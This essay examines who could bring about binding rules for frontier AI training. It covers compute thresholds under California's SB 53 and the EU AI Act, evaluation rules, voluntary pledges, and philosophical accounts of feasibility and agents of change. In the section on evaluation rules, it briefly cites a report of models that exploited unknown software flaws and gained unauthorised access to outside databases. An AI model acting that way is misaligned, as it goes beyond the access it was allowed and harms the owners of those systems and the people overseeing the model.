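# Who could bring about binding rules for frontier AI training: developers, states and the public as plausible agents

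## Binding rules for frontier training and the question of who could bring them about

Frontier training is the training of AI models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached so far, and a company that does it is a frontier developer. The first stage, pretraining, takes months. The company runs an enormous body of text, code and images through a neural network on tens of thousands of specialised chips, and adjusts the network's internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) until the network predicts the material well. Reinforcement learning usually follows, and it also counts as frontier training. In this stage, the company sets the model tasks, scores the results and adjusts the weights again.

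Few companies train frontier models. PBS's *Trump signs executive order*, a news report from June 2026, gives Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as examples of "frontier labs", and Meta and Elon Musk's xAI are usually included too. The list is short mostly because training is so expensive. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, noted that OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 10,000 times as much computation to train as GPT-2 had four years earlier. He expected single training runs to cost billions of dollars and then tens of billions, more than any university, open-source group or start-up could raise, and he thought governments could concentrate on five to ten companies. Rules for frontier training would therefore apply to a handful of rich, conspicuous companies.

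### Compute rules

A compute rule either takes effect once training passes a certain amount of computation ("compute") or caps that amount. The unit is the operation, roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Engineers estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. The six is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Passing the token forward through the network takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working backwards to find out how each parameter should change takes about four more. In many current models only some of the parameters are used for any given token, and only these "active" parameters are counted.

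Training a model with 500 billion active parameters (5 × 10¹¹) on 40 trillion tokens (4 × 10¹³) takes 6 × 5 × 10¹¹ × 4 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), sets its threshold at 10²⁶, as the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) shows, so this model exceeds it by 20%. The model's total is also 12 times the 10²⁵ threshold in the European Union's AI Act.

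With 30 trillion tokens, the same model would use 9 × 10²⁵ operations in pretraining, just under California's threshold. Another 2 × 10²⁵ operations of reinforcement learning would put it over the threshold, because SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original run.

Crossing either threshold brings duties but does not make the training illegal. In California, the company legally becomes a "frontier developer", and most of the obligations fall on frontier developers whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. In the EU, under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the class of models with systemic risk. The company may contest that if it can show from the model's actual capabilities that the risk is absent, according to Technology's Legal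 Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Neither law contains a ceiling on compute, which would be a far more demanding rule.

Belfield favors tying scrutiny to the number of operations used in training because a company knows roughly how much compute it will use before it starts. Tying scrutiny to capabilities would be more direct, but developers and governments often learn of a capability only after training, or even after release. Compute is only a proxy, however. If better algorithms yield the same capability from less computation, dangerous models will fall below the threshold, and Belfield concedes that his proposals would then lose much of their motivation. Legislators seem to have anticipated this problem. The European Commission can amend the EU threshold, and California's Department of Technology must recommend each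 year whether to update the state's definitions.

### Evaluation rules

An evaluation rule requires a test before a developer can go ahead. In the weaker version, the developer must run the test and perhaps publish the result. In the stronger version, the model must pass, and somebody has the power to stop the developer if it fails. Either version can apply at three points.

Before training there is no model to examine, so the evaluation has to be a forecast. Belfield suggested that a company submit a structured argument that the planned run is acceptably safe, much as the builder of a nuclear power plant does. The argument would include evidence on expected capabilities, information security and planned tests. Eventually, a regulator might have to approve the run, as regulators do for rocket launches.

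After training but before internal use, only the developer's own staff and systems have access to the model. They can already use it to write code, run experiments and help build its successor. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the law make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and that a regulator be able to extend the wait (Mynavi News, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*, 2026). SB 53 places lighter requirements on internal use. Large developers must explain how they review risk before using a model "extensively internally", and must send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks they find, by default every three months.

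Governments have mostly concentrated on the release of models to customers or the public. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reported that the order President Trump signed in June 2026 invites companies to submit their most powerful models for federal review up to 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* reads the Act as covering models on the EU market but not those still in research and development.

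A rule that applies only at release leaves a company free to train any model and use it in-house indefinitely. That gap matters because not all the danger comes from customers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, cites models that exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases, and a model need not be on sale to do either. Amodei's proposal would let the authorities block training and internal use as well as release.

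### What makes a rule binding

A rule is binding if those subject to it cannot drop it at will, because someone else can detect and penalise breaches. Frontier developers have adopted many limits that are not binding in this sense.

The simplest limit is a published policy. Amodei's November essay announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him calling that "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, objects that outsiders never saw the original date and won't see the run begin, and that Anthropic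 alone decides when its preparations are good enough. The post accepts that the delay happened, because Anthropic had also mentioned it in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. The limit may well be real and have set Anthropic back, but Anthropic could have ended it at any time.

In September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed an accord with Trump that relies largely on internal and external auditors. The accord is voluntary, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), and Trump has encouraged "self-policing". A company that abandons such a pledge risks little more than embarrassment. Amodei welcomed the accord but argued, as InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reported, that the public is endangered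 if even one company breaks its voluntary commitments.

A contract is a harder case because a court can enforce it. A developer that contracts to give an outside body access to its models is bound for the term of the contract and cannot withdraw early without consequences. But the developer chose whether to sign and on what terms, the other side can release it, and rivals that signed nothing remain free. The freedom of rivals is the most serious of these limits where companies fear falling behind.

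Binding rules usually come from law, though a statute can bind on some points and leave others loose. California's SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. Under the penalty section in Counsel Stack's *California Statutes* (2026), a company that breaches its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue. But the company writes the framework and may rewrite it, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so the framework's content is much less binding than the duty to have one and follow it. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that Anthropic wrote one framework for SB 53 and kept a separate safety policy of its own. He takes this as a sign that companies will file one document for the law and use another in practice.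 There may be more innocent reasons, such as lawyers drafting cautiously when penalties attach, but the statute permits it either way. The maximum penalty for one violation is also small, at 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company right at the $500 million revenue threshold.

A government can still revoke rules that bind developers. Belfield, writing in 2024, treated President Biden's executive order on AI, which included reporting duties for large training runs, as part of the foundation for later regulation. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, ending duties that the developers could not have dropped at will.

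### Four jobs inside "governing"

Governing frontier AI involves four jobs that are often conflated: proposing a rule, enacting it, enforcing it and complying with it. In the case of SB 53, these jobs fell to different groups. Three advocacy groups, Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, sponsored the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Anthropic supported it and industry groups opposed it. The legislature enacted it after amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and took the developers' assessments of internal risk out of public view. The Attorney General enforces the law, and only the developers can comply with it.

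Proposing, enacting, enforcing and complying with a binding rule require different things. A proposer needs expertise and people willing to listen, and a small non-profit can have both. Enacting a rule requires legal authority and, in a legislature, a majority. An enforcer must be able to find out what happens inside a company that has strong reasons to guard its secrets, and to impose a penalty large enough to matter to that company. Complying requires control over the training run.

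So an actor may be well suited to one job and useless for another. Anthropic actively proposes rules. Besides Amodei's essay, it prepared a confidential draft for Congress, which Politico obtained in October. The draft would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). SB 53 uses the same figures to define catastrophic risk. A company in this position can do a good deal to shape a rule, but it cannot pass one, and it would be poor at enforcing one against itself.

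### The argument

Whether anyone should adopt such rules is a separate and disputed question. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who served as Trump's AI adviser, wrote that "unnecessary regulation is the biggest threat to innovation in America", as the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported. ANI's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports that other critics suspect tighter rules would restrict competition and give established companies more influence over industry standards. Representative Greg Casar thinks Amodei's proposals are too weak and wants a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable". Someone who thinks binding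 rules are a mistake can still want to know who might impose them. The two questions are related, though, because an agent who believes a rule is harmful is less likely to try to bring it about.

There is a pessimistic answer to the question of who could bring binding rules about. The version here is a reconstruction, in five steps:

1. Binding rules for frontier training will arise only if some agent brings them about.
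2. A plausible agent must be both able and willing to do so.
3. Frontier developers are able, but unwilling to be bound.
4. Outside actors (states, voters, local communities, campaign groups, and employees acting on their own account) are willing, but unable.
5. So there is at present no plausible agent.

Here, an agent is "able" to the extent that it is likely to succeed if it tries, an idea that comes from theories of political feasibility. It is "willing" if it will try of its own accord. An agent still counts as plausible if it could become able or might realistically become willing, which makes the conclusion harder to reach than it looks. Developers resist binding rules today and outsiders lack power today, but the conclusion holds only if both are unlikely to change.

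The claims that developers are "able" and outside actors "unable" must both concern the ability to bring about a *binding* rule. It is easy to agree with the first while thinking of compliance and with the second while thinking of enactment or enforcement, but then the argument compares two different abilities. OpenAI could postpone a training run tomorrow, but a company's power to hold back its own training does not obviously enable it to bring about a binding rule.

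The argument also doesn't allow for agents who act together. SB 53 began with advocacy groups that had no power to legislate, and it became law because a legislature took it up. If a willing group and an able one can jointly count as an agent, both halves of the argument could be true of each actor separately and the conclusion could still be false.

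## Feasibility: what an agent would achieve if it tried

The idea of measuring an agent's ability by what would happen if it tried comes from political philosophy and is fairly new. Silva (2019) notes that philosophers had rarely discussed feasibility in its own right until 2012, when *Political Feasibility*, by Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, set out a systematic account.

Feasibility here means what an agent would achieve if it tried, so being unwilling to do something doesn't make it infeasible. *A Multifunctional Account of Political Feasibility* (Carey 2025) quotes the philosopher David Estlund's example of dancing like a chicken in front of your boss, which is easy but which you will almost certainly never do. If "feasible" meant "likely", the dance would be infeasible for you, and people could escape any duty by being firmly enough against it. Under that definition, a frontier developer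 could make a safety rule infeasible for itself by resolving never to accept it.

### Agent, action, outcome and context

Gilabert and Lawford-Smith hold that a claim about feasibility relates an agent, an action, an outcome and a context. "Binding rules are feasible" includes only the outcome. A complete claim would be that California's legislature (the agent) could require outside testing before release (the outcome) by passing a statute (the action) while federal law leaves the states free to regulate (the context). The claim may well be false if the agent is a city council instead, or if Congress has overridden state AI laws.

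Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, uses emigration from North Korea to show that feasibility depends on who is acting. It is highly feasible for Kim Jong-un to lift the restrictions on leaving, but not very feasible for Australia to take in North Korean immigrants, because Kim would have to lift them and he won't.

She distinguishes two senses of the word. In the yes-or-no sense, an outcome O is feasible if some agent has an available action A that gives it any chance at all:

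P(O | A) > 0

The expression on the left means "the probability of O, given A". Only hard constraints can bring it to zero. These include the laws of logic and nature, and also limits that hold for a time, such as the most money a builder could raise for a project. Almost any political proposal passes this test, so it is little help in choosing between proposals. Lawford-Smith therefore puts more weight on a sense that admits degrees:

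feasibility of O = P(O | A*), where A* is the agent's best available action

We should judge what an agent could achieve by its best action, because an agent can fail just by trying badly. For example, you can break a window if throwing a brick at it would work, even though staring at it would not.

Soft constraints, such as economic conditions, institutions, culture and other people's motivation, lower the probability that an agent would succeed if it tried, but not to zero. The agent's own motivation and the effort required don't count as soft constraints. Betting all your money on black at a casino takes no effort, but it doubles your money slightly less than half the time. A company might find it agonising to delay a training run and still be certain to succeed if it decided to.

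Feasibility depends on other people's motivation but not on the agent's own, so it is easy to count one obstacle twice. Voters may be unable to bring about a compute rule mainly because legislators don't want one. The legislators' reluctance is a soft constraint on the voters, but it does not reduce what the legislators could achieve if they tried. In the five-step argument that no plausible agent exists, part of what looks like outside actors' inability may therefore be the unwillingness of some of them.

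Lawford-Smith adds that an outcome has to be reasonably stable. President Biden's executive order on AI brought about reporting duties, but not stable ones.

### Gaining ability over time

An agent that would fail today can sometimes act now to succeed later. Lawford-Smith can't speak Portuguese, but she can enrol in a class, so she has the ability to speak it later. Citizens who haven't registered can't vote, but it would be odd to call their voting infeasible if registering takes one online form. Philosophers call this dynamic or diachronic feasibility. Hamlin (2017), in *Feasibility Four Ways*, notes that Gilabert's later work connects it with "dynamic duties", roughly duties to expand what one is able to do.

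Suppose, with invented figures, that a state agency has a 10% chance of enforcing an evaluation rule with its present staff. A hiring programme has a 70% chance of working, and if it works, the agency's chance of enforcing the rule rises to 50%. Starting the programme therefore raises the agency's overall chance to 38% (0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10%), so judging the agency only by its present staff would badly understate its ability. That figure holds only if the task stays the same size, which is doubtful when models are changing faster than a government can recruit.

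Dynamic feasibility can also be far too permissive. Every country could take steps now that, if all the others took them too, would lead to a carbon-neutral world. Lawford-Smith does not want to call that outcome feasible on those grounds, because doing so ignores how hard it is to get countries to act together. She therefore separates the agent in question from everyone else on whom the outcome depends. A government can build up an inspectorate largely by its own decisions, but it can't secure another government's consent to a treaty that way.

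### Agents who cannot try, and agents who do not know how

The conditional account, which defines feasibility as the probability of success given an attempt, has a problem when the agent cannot make the attempt. In 1968 the philosopher Keith Lehrer described a man whose pathological aversion to red sweets makes him unable to choose to take one from a bowl. If he did choose to, he would succeed, since nothing is wrong with his arm. The conditional account therefore implies that taking a sweet is almost perfectly feasible for him, which seems wrong.

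Southwood's *Feasibility as deliberation-worthiness* gives a similar case. Alarice, a world-class pianist, associates the tune "Chopsticks" with something terrible in her childhood and is psychologically incapable of deciding to play it. Lawford-Smith allows that very strong pathologies reduce feasibility, because someone with such a pathology would fail even if she tried. That reply doesn't cover Alarice, who would play the tune without difficulty if she could bring herself to try.

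Some organisations may be unable to make a decision, even though organisations don't have phobias. If a committee must act unanimously and nothing can change one member's opposition, it can't make the decision, however easily its members could carry it out. The committee's position is closer to Alarice's than to the reluctant chicken dancer's.

Ignorance causes a different problem for Lawford-Smith's formula. Suppose someone tries to open a safe without knowing its six-digit code. Her chance of opening it on one attempt is one in a million. But applied literally, the formula assumes she takes the best available action, which is to enter the correct code. Since she is physically able to press those digits, the formula gives her a 100% chance of success. Lawford-Smith could reply that ignorance is itself a hard constraint, as she says of people who speak only one language. Her formula would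 then have to be restricted to actions that the agent knows how to choose.

Stemplowska (2016), in *Feasibility*, gives two cases in which success is physically possible, but only by luck. In the first, a prisoner could escape by pressing a particular stone in the wall, but doesn't know that it opens a secret passage. In the second, two people in separate rooms, each with 1,000 numbered buttons, can save a life only by pressing the same number, but they cannot communicate.

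Even if a legislature gave a regulator full power to stop any dangerous model, the regulator would achieve little without a test that reliably identified the dangerous ones. A compute rule requires less knowledge, since the regulator has to count operations rather than recognise danger, but compute is an imperfect proxy for it.

### Four alternatives to the conditional account

Stemplowska proposes to replace "if it tried" with two requirements. Some incentive must exist that would lead the agent to try and probably succeed, and the agent must already know how to perform the action, rather than learn it from the offer of the incentive. She restated the incentive requirement in *The incentives account of feasibility* (2020) as an alternative to Estlund's conditional account, which she considers too permissive. The man with the aversion fails the incentive requirement if no reward could get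 him to take a sweet. The person at the safe fails the knowledge requirement.

The incentive need only be conceivable. Stemplowska allows even eternal beauty or immortality, because she wants to find out whether the agent is able to will the action, whatever its actual payoffs. She also does not treat a moral objection as an inability. An action remains feasible for someone who would respond to incentives if they did not believe the action was wrong. An official who thinks AI regulation is wrong in principle is therefore still able to regulate.

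Stemplowska would judge a developer by asking whether anything at all could induce it to submit to a binding rule, and whether its people know how to comply. Something could presumably induce most companies to submit, so the verdict will usually depend on know-how. She borrows the philosopher G. A. Cohen's distinction between difficulty and cost. Cycling from Oxford to Heathrow with a passenger is difficult, while kissing a frog is easy but costly because it is disgusting. On her account, only difficulty reduces feasibility. Holding back a training run is costly for a developer, while proving to outsiders that no hidden run is under way is difficult.

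Southwood argues that people use the concept of feasibility to settle which actions it makes sense to deliberate about. When we deliberate, we aim to determine what we do by deciding what to do. An action is therefore infeasible if something insurmountable prevents the agent from performing it, from deciding to perform it, or from succeeding because of that decision. Alarice cannot make the decision, and the person at the safe could succeed only by a fluke, like hitting the bullseye 100 times in a row while blindfolded.

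Southwood holds that neither costs nor an organisation's goals make an action infeasible. He considers whether the US Republican Party could adopt radical gun control. The party can deliberate about it, and people who call it infeasible probably mean that no way of doing it fits the party's values and its aim of winning elections. A developer that calls a limit on training infeasible may similarly mean "infeasible if we are to keep our lead". Keeping its lead may be a strong reason against the limit, but the company still has a decision to make. For a state, Southwood would ask whether its decision could reliably settle the outcome. It might settle whether a domestic statute passes, but it would not settle whether training stops worldwide. He warns that mistaken judgements of infeasibility tend to persist, because people stop deliberating about the option and so don't discover the mistake.

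Southwood criticises Stemplowska's account as arbitrary because it treats an emotional block, but not a moral conviction, as making an action infeasible. He suspects that we can explain this difference only if we already know which actions are worth deliberating about. Under his own account, which avoids this problem, success need only be likely enough to make an action fit for deliberation. That threshold is less useful than a probability for comparing two agents.

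As Carey and Southwood describe a 2015 article by David Wiens, another political philosopher, an outcome lies within the "feasibility frontier" only if it is compatible with the resources we have or could obtain from them through a series of conversions and investments. These resources are institutional and cultural as well as financial. For a state, the test would be whether it could turn money, legal authority and trained staff into a working inspectorate. For a developer, it would be whether the company could pay for the evaluations and the delay, and whether its internal controls could ensure compliance. Wiens offers the test as necessary for feasibility but not sufficient. For example, winning the lottery is compatible with the resources of anyone who can afford a ticket, but that does not make winning feasible.

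In the *Canadian Journal of Philosophy*, Carey argues that we need not choose a single account, because judgements of feasibility have several uses. Southwood's account helps us decide what deserves discussion. Estlund's and Stemplowska's help us allocate blame, since a person who fails to act only because they lack motivation is still blameworthy. Carey also finds a comparative use in Wiens's work, in which a proposal has a precedent if it resembles something that has succeeded elsewhere. We can't tell from any of these accounts how likely an outcome is. Carey says we need the actual probability that the agent will try.

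Carey's example is a campaign against capital punishment. Suppose the campaigners know that appeals to human dignity will move few voters and complaints about the expense will move many. The voters could respond to the appeal to dignity, and Carey thinks the campaigners may blame them if they don't. But it would be irresponsible to plan the campaign as though they will. By the same reasoning, a developer that could accept binding rules but refuses may deserve blame, but its ability to accept them is a poor reason to expect that it will. Carey seems right, and his predictive use is the most relevant here because a plausible agent has to be one that might really act.

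### When the agent is a group

Apart from a few powerful individuals, all the candidates for bringing about binding rules are groups. According to Hamlin's summary of the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, a group must meet three conditions to be an agent. It must have something like beliefs about its environment, something like desires that motivate it, and the ability to act on its environment in pursuit of what it wants. A frontier developer appears to meet all three. It forms official assessments of what its models can do, has commercial and other aims, and can start or stop a training run. A government agency with a mandate, analysts and enforcement powers appears to meet them too.

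Whether firms and states are agents is not settled. Silva (2023), in *The Philosophy of Feasibility*, rejects one important argument for treating them as agents. If organisations were not agents, we would have to restate claims about what OpenAI or the United States can do as claims about directors, engineers, legislators and officials. That would be laborious, but we could still ask who could bring about a rule.

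Lawford-Smith counts a group as an agent only if it can make decisions. In her example, the grapes in a vineyard need picking before they spoil. A fruit-pickers' union can get them picked because it has a procedure for coordinating its members. Unorganised people who live nearby are not an agent, even if there are enough of them to do the work. They could become one by organising, but that depends on others being willing to join.

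"Humanity could stop training frontier models" has the same defect on a larger scale. Humanity has no procedure for forming views or making decisions, and nobody can instruct it. Training would certainly stop if everyone tried to stop it, so on the conditional account stopping looks highly feasible. Stemplowska illustrates the problem by imagining that everyone who can touch their nose does so next Tuesday. Nearly everyone would succeed if they tried, but most people would have no way of knowing they were supposed to take part, so it's unclear what "everyone trying" would consist of.

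The answer changes if the agent is the handful of frontier developers rather than humanity. Stemplowska accepts that some uncoordinated groups can act, provided that each member knows its own part. She suggests that eliminating child prostitution may be feasible in this sense and yet extremely unlikely. Each developer knows how to refrain from a training run, and some conceivable set of incentives would presumably get all of them to refrain. A simultaneous halt may well be feasible on her account, then, even though the developers are not a group agent. On Lawford-Smith's account, it is not feasible for them together until they organise. Even on Stemplowska's account, the halt would not be a binding rule, because any of the companies could resume training at will.

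Developers sometimes have reason to think that acting alone would be useless. Stemplowska discusses a case of Estlund's in which a patient will die unless one doctor, Slice, cuts and another, Patch, stitches. Cutting without stitching would only make the death more painful. Each expects the other to go golfing, so each goes golfing. Stemplowska concludes that saving the patient was not feasible for them, but her conclusion holds only if they had no means of communicating. The heads of the leading developers can communicate, and they signed a joint accord in September 2026, so they can use this excuse only if they also tried to agree on something stronger and failed.

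What counts as "trying" is also ambiguous when the agent is a group. If a legislature tries to enact a rule only when it holds a final vote with a majority in favour, it will almost always succeed, at least where no executive can veto the result. If it tries whenever some members introduce a bill, it will succeed far less often. Anyone estimating a legislature's ability has to specify where the attempt begins, because a later starting point raises the estimate of its ability and lowers the probability that it will try.

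### Combining ability with the chance of trying

Carey's predictive judgement can be written as a product, if we assume that the agent's success requires an attempt:

chance of success = chance of trying × chance of success if it tries

The following figures are invented.

| | Chance of trying | Chance of success if it tries | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 5% | 60% | 3% |
| Agent B | 70% | 10% | 7% |

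Agent A is six times as able as agent B, but less than half as likely to bring about the outcome. Ranking them by ability alone would put the wrong agent first. This is one reason to treat willingness as a separate requirement, as the philosopher Ben Laurence does.

Agent A may still be the better one to persuade. Raising A's chance of trying by ten percentage points, from 5% to 15%, would lift its overall chance of success from 3% to 9%. The same increase for B, from 70% to 80%, would lift its overall chance only from 7% to 8%. For B, it is more useful to build ability. Raising B's chance of succeeding if it tries by ten points would double its overall chance to 14%, while the same increase would add only half a point to A's. So an advocate needs to know the current chances, which of them can be changed, and how much effort that would take.

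The 60% in the table also needs care, because agents tend to try when conditions are good. If a government introduces AI bills only after a scandal has softened the opposition, its record will measure how often it succeeds after scandals. It might do much worse if campaigners pushed it into trying in an ordinary year. Lawford-Smith acknowledges that conditional probabilities may be a problem here and suggests that a counterfactual could replace them. The question would then be what would happen if the agent tried now, regardless of what usually leads it to try.

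The product also leaves out any effect that one agent's decision has on the other's. Suppose A's 5% chance of trying applies only when B stays out, and that an attempt by B raises it to 20%. A then has a 12% chance of success when B tries and a 3% chance when B doesn't. Since B tries 70% of the time, A's overall chance is 9.3%, about three times the figure in the table. Much of B's value now lies in making A more likely to try, and B could have that effect even if all its own attempts failed. If an attempt by B instead makes A refuse altogether, A's overall chance drops to 0.9%, and B's 70% chance of trying becomes a reason for pessimism about A.

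## Willingness: when an able agent still cannot be counted on

An agent that would certainly succeed if it tried may still never try. The philosopher Ben Laurence argues that reformers should not base their plans on such an agent, however powerful it is.

Non-ideal theory is the part of political philosophy that deals with what to do in an unjust society. Its usual tasks are to identify an injustice, find its causes and propose remedies that are morally permissible and likely to work. Laurence (2019), in *The Question of the Agent of Change*, adds that the theorist must identify a plausible agent who might bring about the remedy. He criticises philosophers who say what "we" must do without asking how anybody's conduct enters into the problem or its solution. He also criticises those who mainly list the duties people are neglecting and the further duties this neglect creates. For example,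 "We should require independent tests of frontier models" leaves out who would impose the tests. "Developers have a duty to test their models" names someone, but leaves open who will act if developers neglect that duty.

### Laurence's agent of change

*Agents of Change* (Laurence 2021) gives the fullest version of the account. An agent of change acts intentionally and voluntarily to overcome an injustice. If a developer's model causes a disaster and Congress responds with a strict law, the developer helped to cause the law but did not intend it, so it was not an agent of change. A developer that submits to testing because a court orders it to acts intentionally but not voluntarily, so it is not an agent of change either.

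A plausible agent must be willing to pursue the change, or at least have a realistic chance of becoming willing. Laurence needs this condition because he, like Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, treats feasibility as conditional on trying, so a change can count as highly feasible for an agent that will never try.

The word "realistically" excludes many cases, such as an official who would regulate AI only in return for eternal life. On Stemplowska's account, the official is able to regulate it, but nobody can make the offer, so there is no reason to expect the official to have a change of mind.

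*Justice in Theory and Practice* (Laurence 2023), a later overview of the field, lists three criteria for agents of change: dynamic power, which includes power an agent could build up; motivation; and "normative appropriateness", which concerns who ought to have a role or a voice in the change. Sudarshan (2022), reviewing *Agents of Change*, gives people who suffer oppression, or who are in close contact with it, as examples of appropriate agents. The five-step argument about frontier training uses only ability and willingness. This makes it easier for developers to qualify, since many people would object to a company writing the law on its own evaluations even if it were able and willing to do so.

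### The corporate community and labour reform

Laurence applies the test to radical labour reform. Employers acting together could achieve it by changing the terms of employment. He nevertheless rules them out because they are distant from the harm, profit from it, and hold an ideology that supports the existing arrangement.

Laurence treats these three reasons as empirical. An employer could in principle want reform, and one or more of the reasons might be false in a particular industry. Anyone who applies the argument to frontier developers therefore has to check whether each reason holds for them, because the fact that they are companies does not show that it does.

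The ideology probably matters most to whether someone can realistically change their mind. A distant person can learn about a harm, and some people give up a profit once they see how it hurts others. But an employer who believes the market already treats workers fairly can hear the same reports and see nothing to correct.

Laurence argues that workers cannot make employers the agents of reform by forcing them to accept it, because an agent that others must force is part of the obstacle. If workers strike until the company signs a better contract, the company's signature is necessary, but the workers brought about the change.

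He says something similar about governments. A reform may need a law, but that alone doesn't make the government the agent of change. Legislators may pass the law only because a movement has made refusing too damaging for them. California's legislature enacted SB 53 after three advocacy groups had sponsored it, and we can't tell from the vote alone whether the legislators wanted the law or gave in to pressure.

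The line between persuading an agent and forcing it is not sharp, though. A senator who votes for a bill because her constituents want it is responding to elections as she should, and it would be odd to call her an obstacle. A senator who fights the bill and votes for it only when she is about to lose her seat is much closer to being an obstacle. Their votes count the same, and a majority may well include senators of both kinds.

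### Will not, cannot and need not

An unwilling agent often claims to be unable ("we can't slow down") or to have no obligation ("nobody can expect us to"). Estlund (2011) separates these claims in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*. His working definition of ability, a version of the conditional account, is that a person can do something if she would tend to succeed were she to try and not give up.

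Estlund then imagines Bill, who dumps his rubbish by the side of the road because disposing of it properly is more trouble. Bill would succeed in stopping if he tried and kept at it, but he can't bring himself to, because of selfishness rather than any phobia, compulsion or illness. Estlund thinks it would be silly to release him from the duty for that. Estlund (2020), in *Precis of Utopophobia*, calls him Messy Bill and imagines a queue of people behind him, each with the same excuse. If selfishness doesn't excuse Bill, it doesn't excuse Nina or Kim, and the same would be true if the queue contained the whole human race.

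So a developer can't escape a duty by saying that all its rivals are just as eager to win. It may have a better excuse, however. Bill's duty doesn't depend on what Nina does with her rubbish, but if one developer stops training and the others carry on, the public may be no safer. For cases of this type, Estlund proposes a "plural requirement", which no single agent bears. For two developers, A and B, it would have three parts:

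- if A stops, B has an obligation to stop;
- if B stops, A has an obligation to stop;
- it ought to be the case that both stop.

If both developers carry on, neither has broken an obligation of its own, yet something that ought to have happened has not. A developer may therefore be right that it has no duty to stop alone, but that gives it no reason to resist a rule that would stop both.

Not everyone accepts Estlund's view of Bill. Southwood, in *The Relevance of Human Nature*, describes it as a forceful attack on apparent common sense. Wiens thinks it is mistaken, and Estlund (2015) is a reply to him. The dispute matters less than it seems to in the search for a plausible agent, because it concerns whether Bill has a duty, and the example already stipulates that he won't perform it.

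Estlund agrees that plans have to allow for this. He distinguishes principles, which can demand more than people will ever do, from institutional proposals, which are worthless if they ignore how people will behave. His example is a scheme by Joseph Carens in which the state equalises incomes through taxation and everybody still works to earn as much as possible before tax. Society might have a duty to set up the scheme and comply with it, but setting it up may still be a mistake if people won't comply. A compute rule that relied on developers to report their own training runs would carry the same danger. It could do good if they reported honestly, but if they did not, it might be worse than no rule, because the public would think that training was being monitored.

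Unwillingness may also be easier to change than inability. Estlund points out that what people can bring themselves to do often depends on the threats and incentives they face. A fine might strengthen Bill's willpower, for example, though Estlund thinks some threats and incentives would be too oppressive to use.

### Planning on what an agent will do

A well-known puzzle is how far an agent's predictable failures affect what it ought to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) traces the standard case, Professor Procrastinate, to Holly Smith in 1978. A student asks the professor to review a paper before a job talk. If the professor agrees and does the review, the student will get a first-rate offer. If the professor declines, the student will get mediocre comments from someone else and a second-rate offer. If the professor agrees but doesn't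 do it, the student will get no offer. The professor is able to do the review, but if she agrees, she will freely put it off and never do it.

Possibilists say the professor ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best course open to her. Actualists say she ought to decline, because of what would actually happen if she agreed. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter defended actualism in 1986, using a version of the case in which the professor has to write a book review. Their view seems contradictory, since it implies both that he ought to say no and that he ought to say yes and then write. They reply, in a passage reproduced in the blog post *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), that he can still do everything he ought to do. He ought to say no only because he would not write the review if he said yes. If he did say yes and write it, that reason would no longer apply.

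The puzzle is about the professor's obligations, but the student also has a decision to make. Suppose, with invented values, that a first-rate offer is worth 10 to the student, a second-rate offer 6 and no offer 0. Let p be the chance that the professor does the review if she agrees. Asking her is the better choice only if

10p > 6

so p has to be above 60%. Her skill as a reviewer explains why a finished review is worth 10, but it doesn't make her any more likely to finish. Even a possibilist can tell the student to ask somebody else.

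A government choosing between voluntary testing and legislation is in a similar position to the student. As Carey recommends, it should plan around what developers will probably do, and consider what they are able to do only when assigning blame. Unlike the student, the government can change how likely developers are to act. A credible threat to legislate might make them much more likely to run their voluntary tests on time.

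### Weak political will

Groups can also fail to do what they have judged best. Philosophers call this weakness of will, or akrasia, in individuals. *Weakness of Political Will* (Hernandez Flowerman 2024) extends the idea to governments and other groups that have a decision procedure and keep their identity when their members change. On this account, a government's will is the whole system by which it moves itself to act, and popular support is only one input. The paper cites a 2019 Pew report in which most Americans said the United States was doing too little about climate change, but this support had not produced major legislation.

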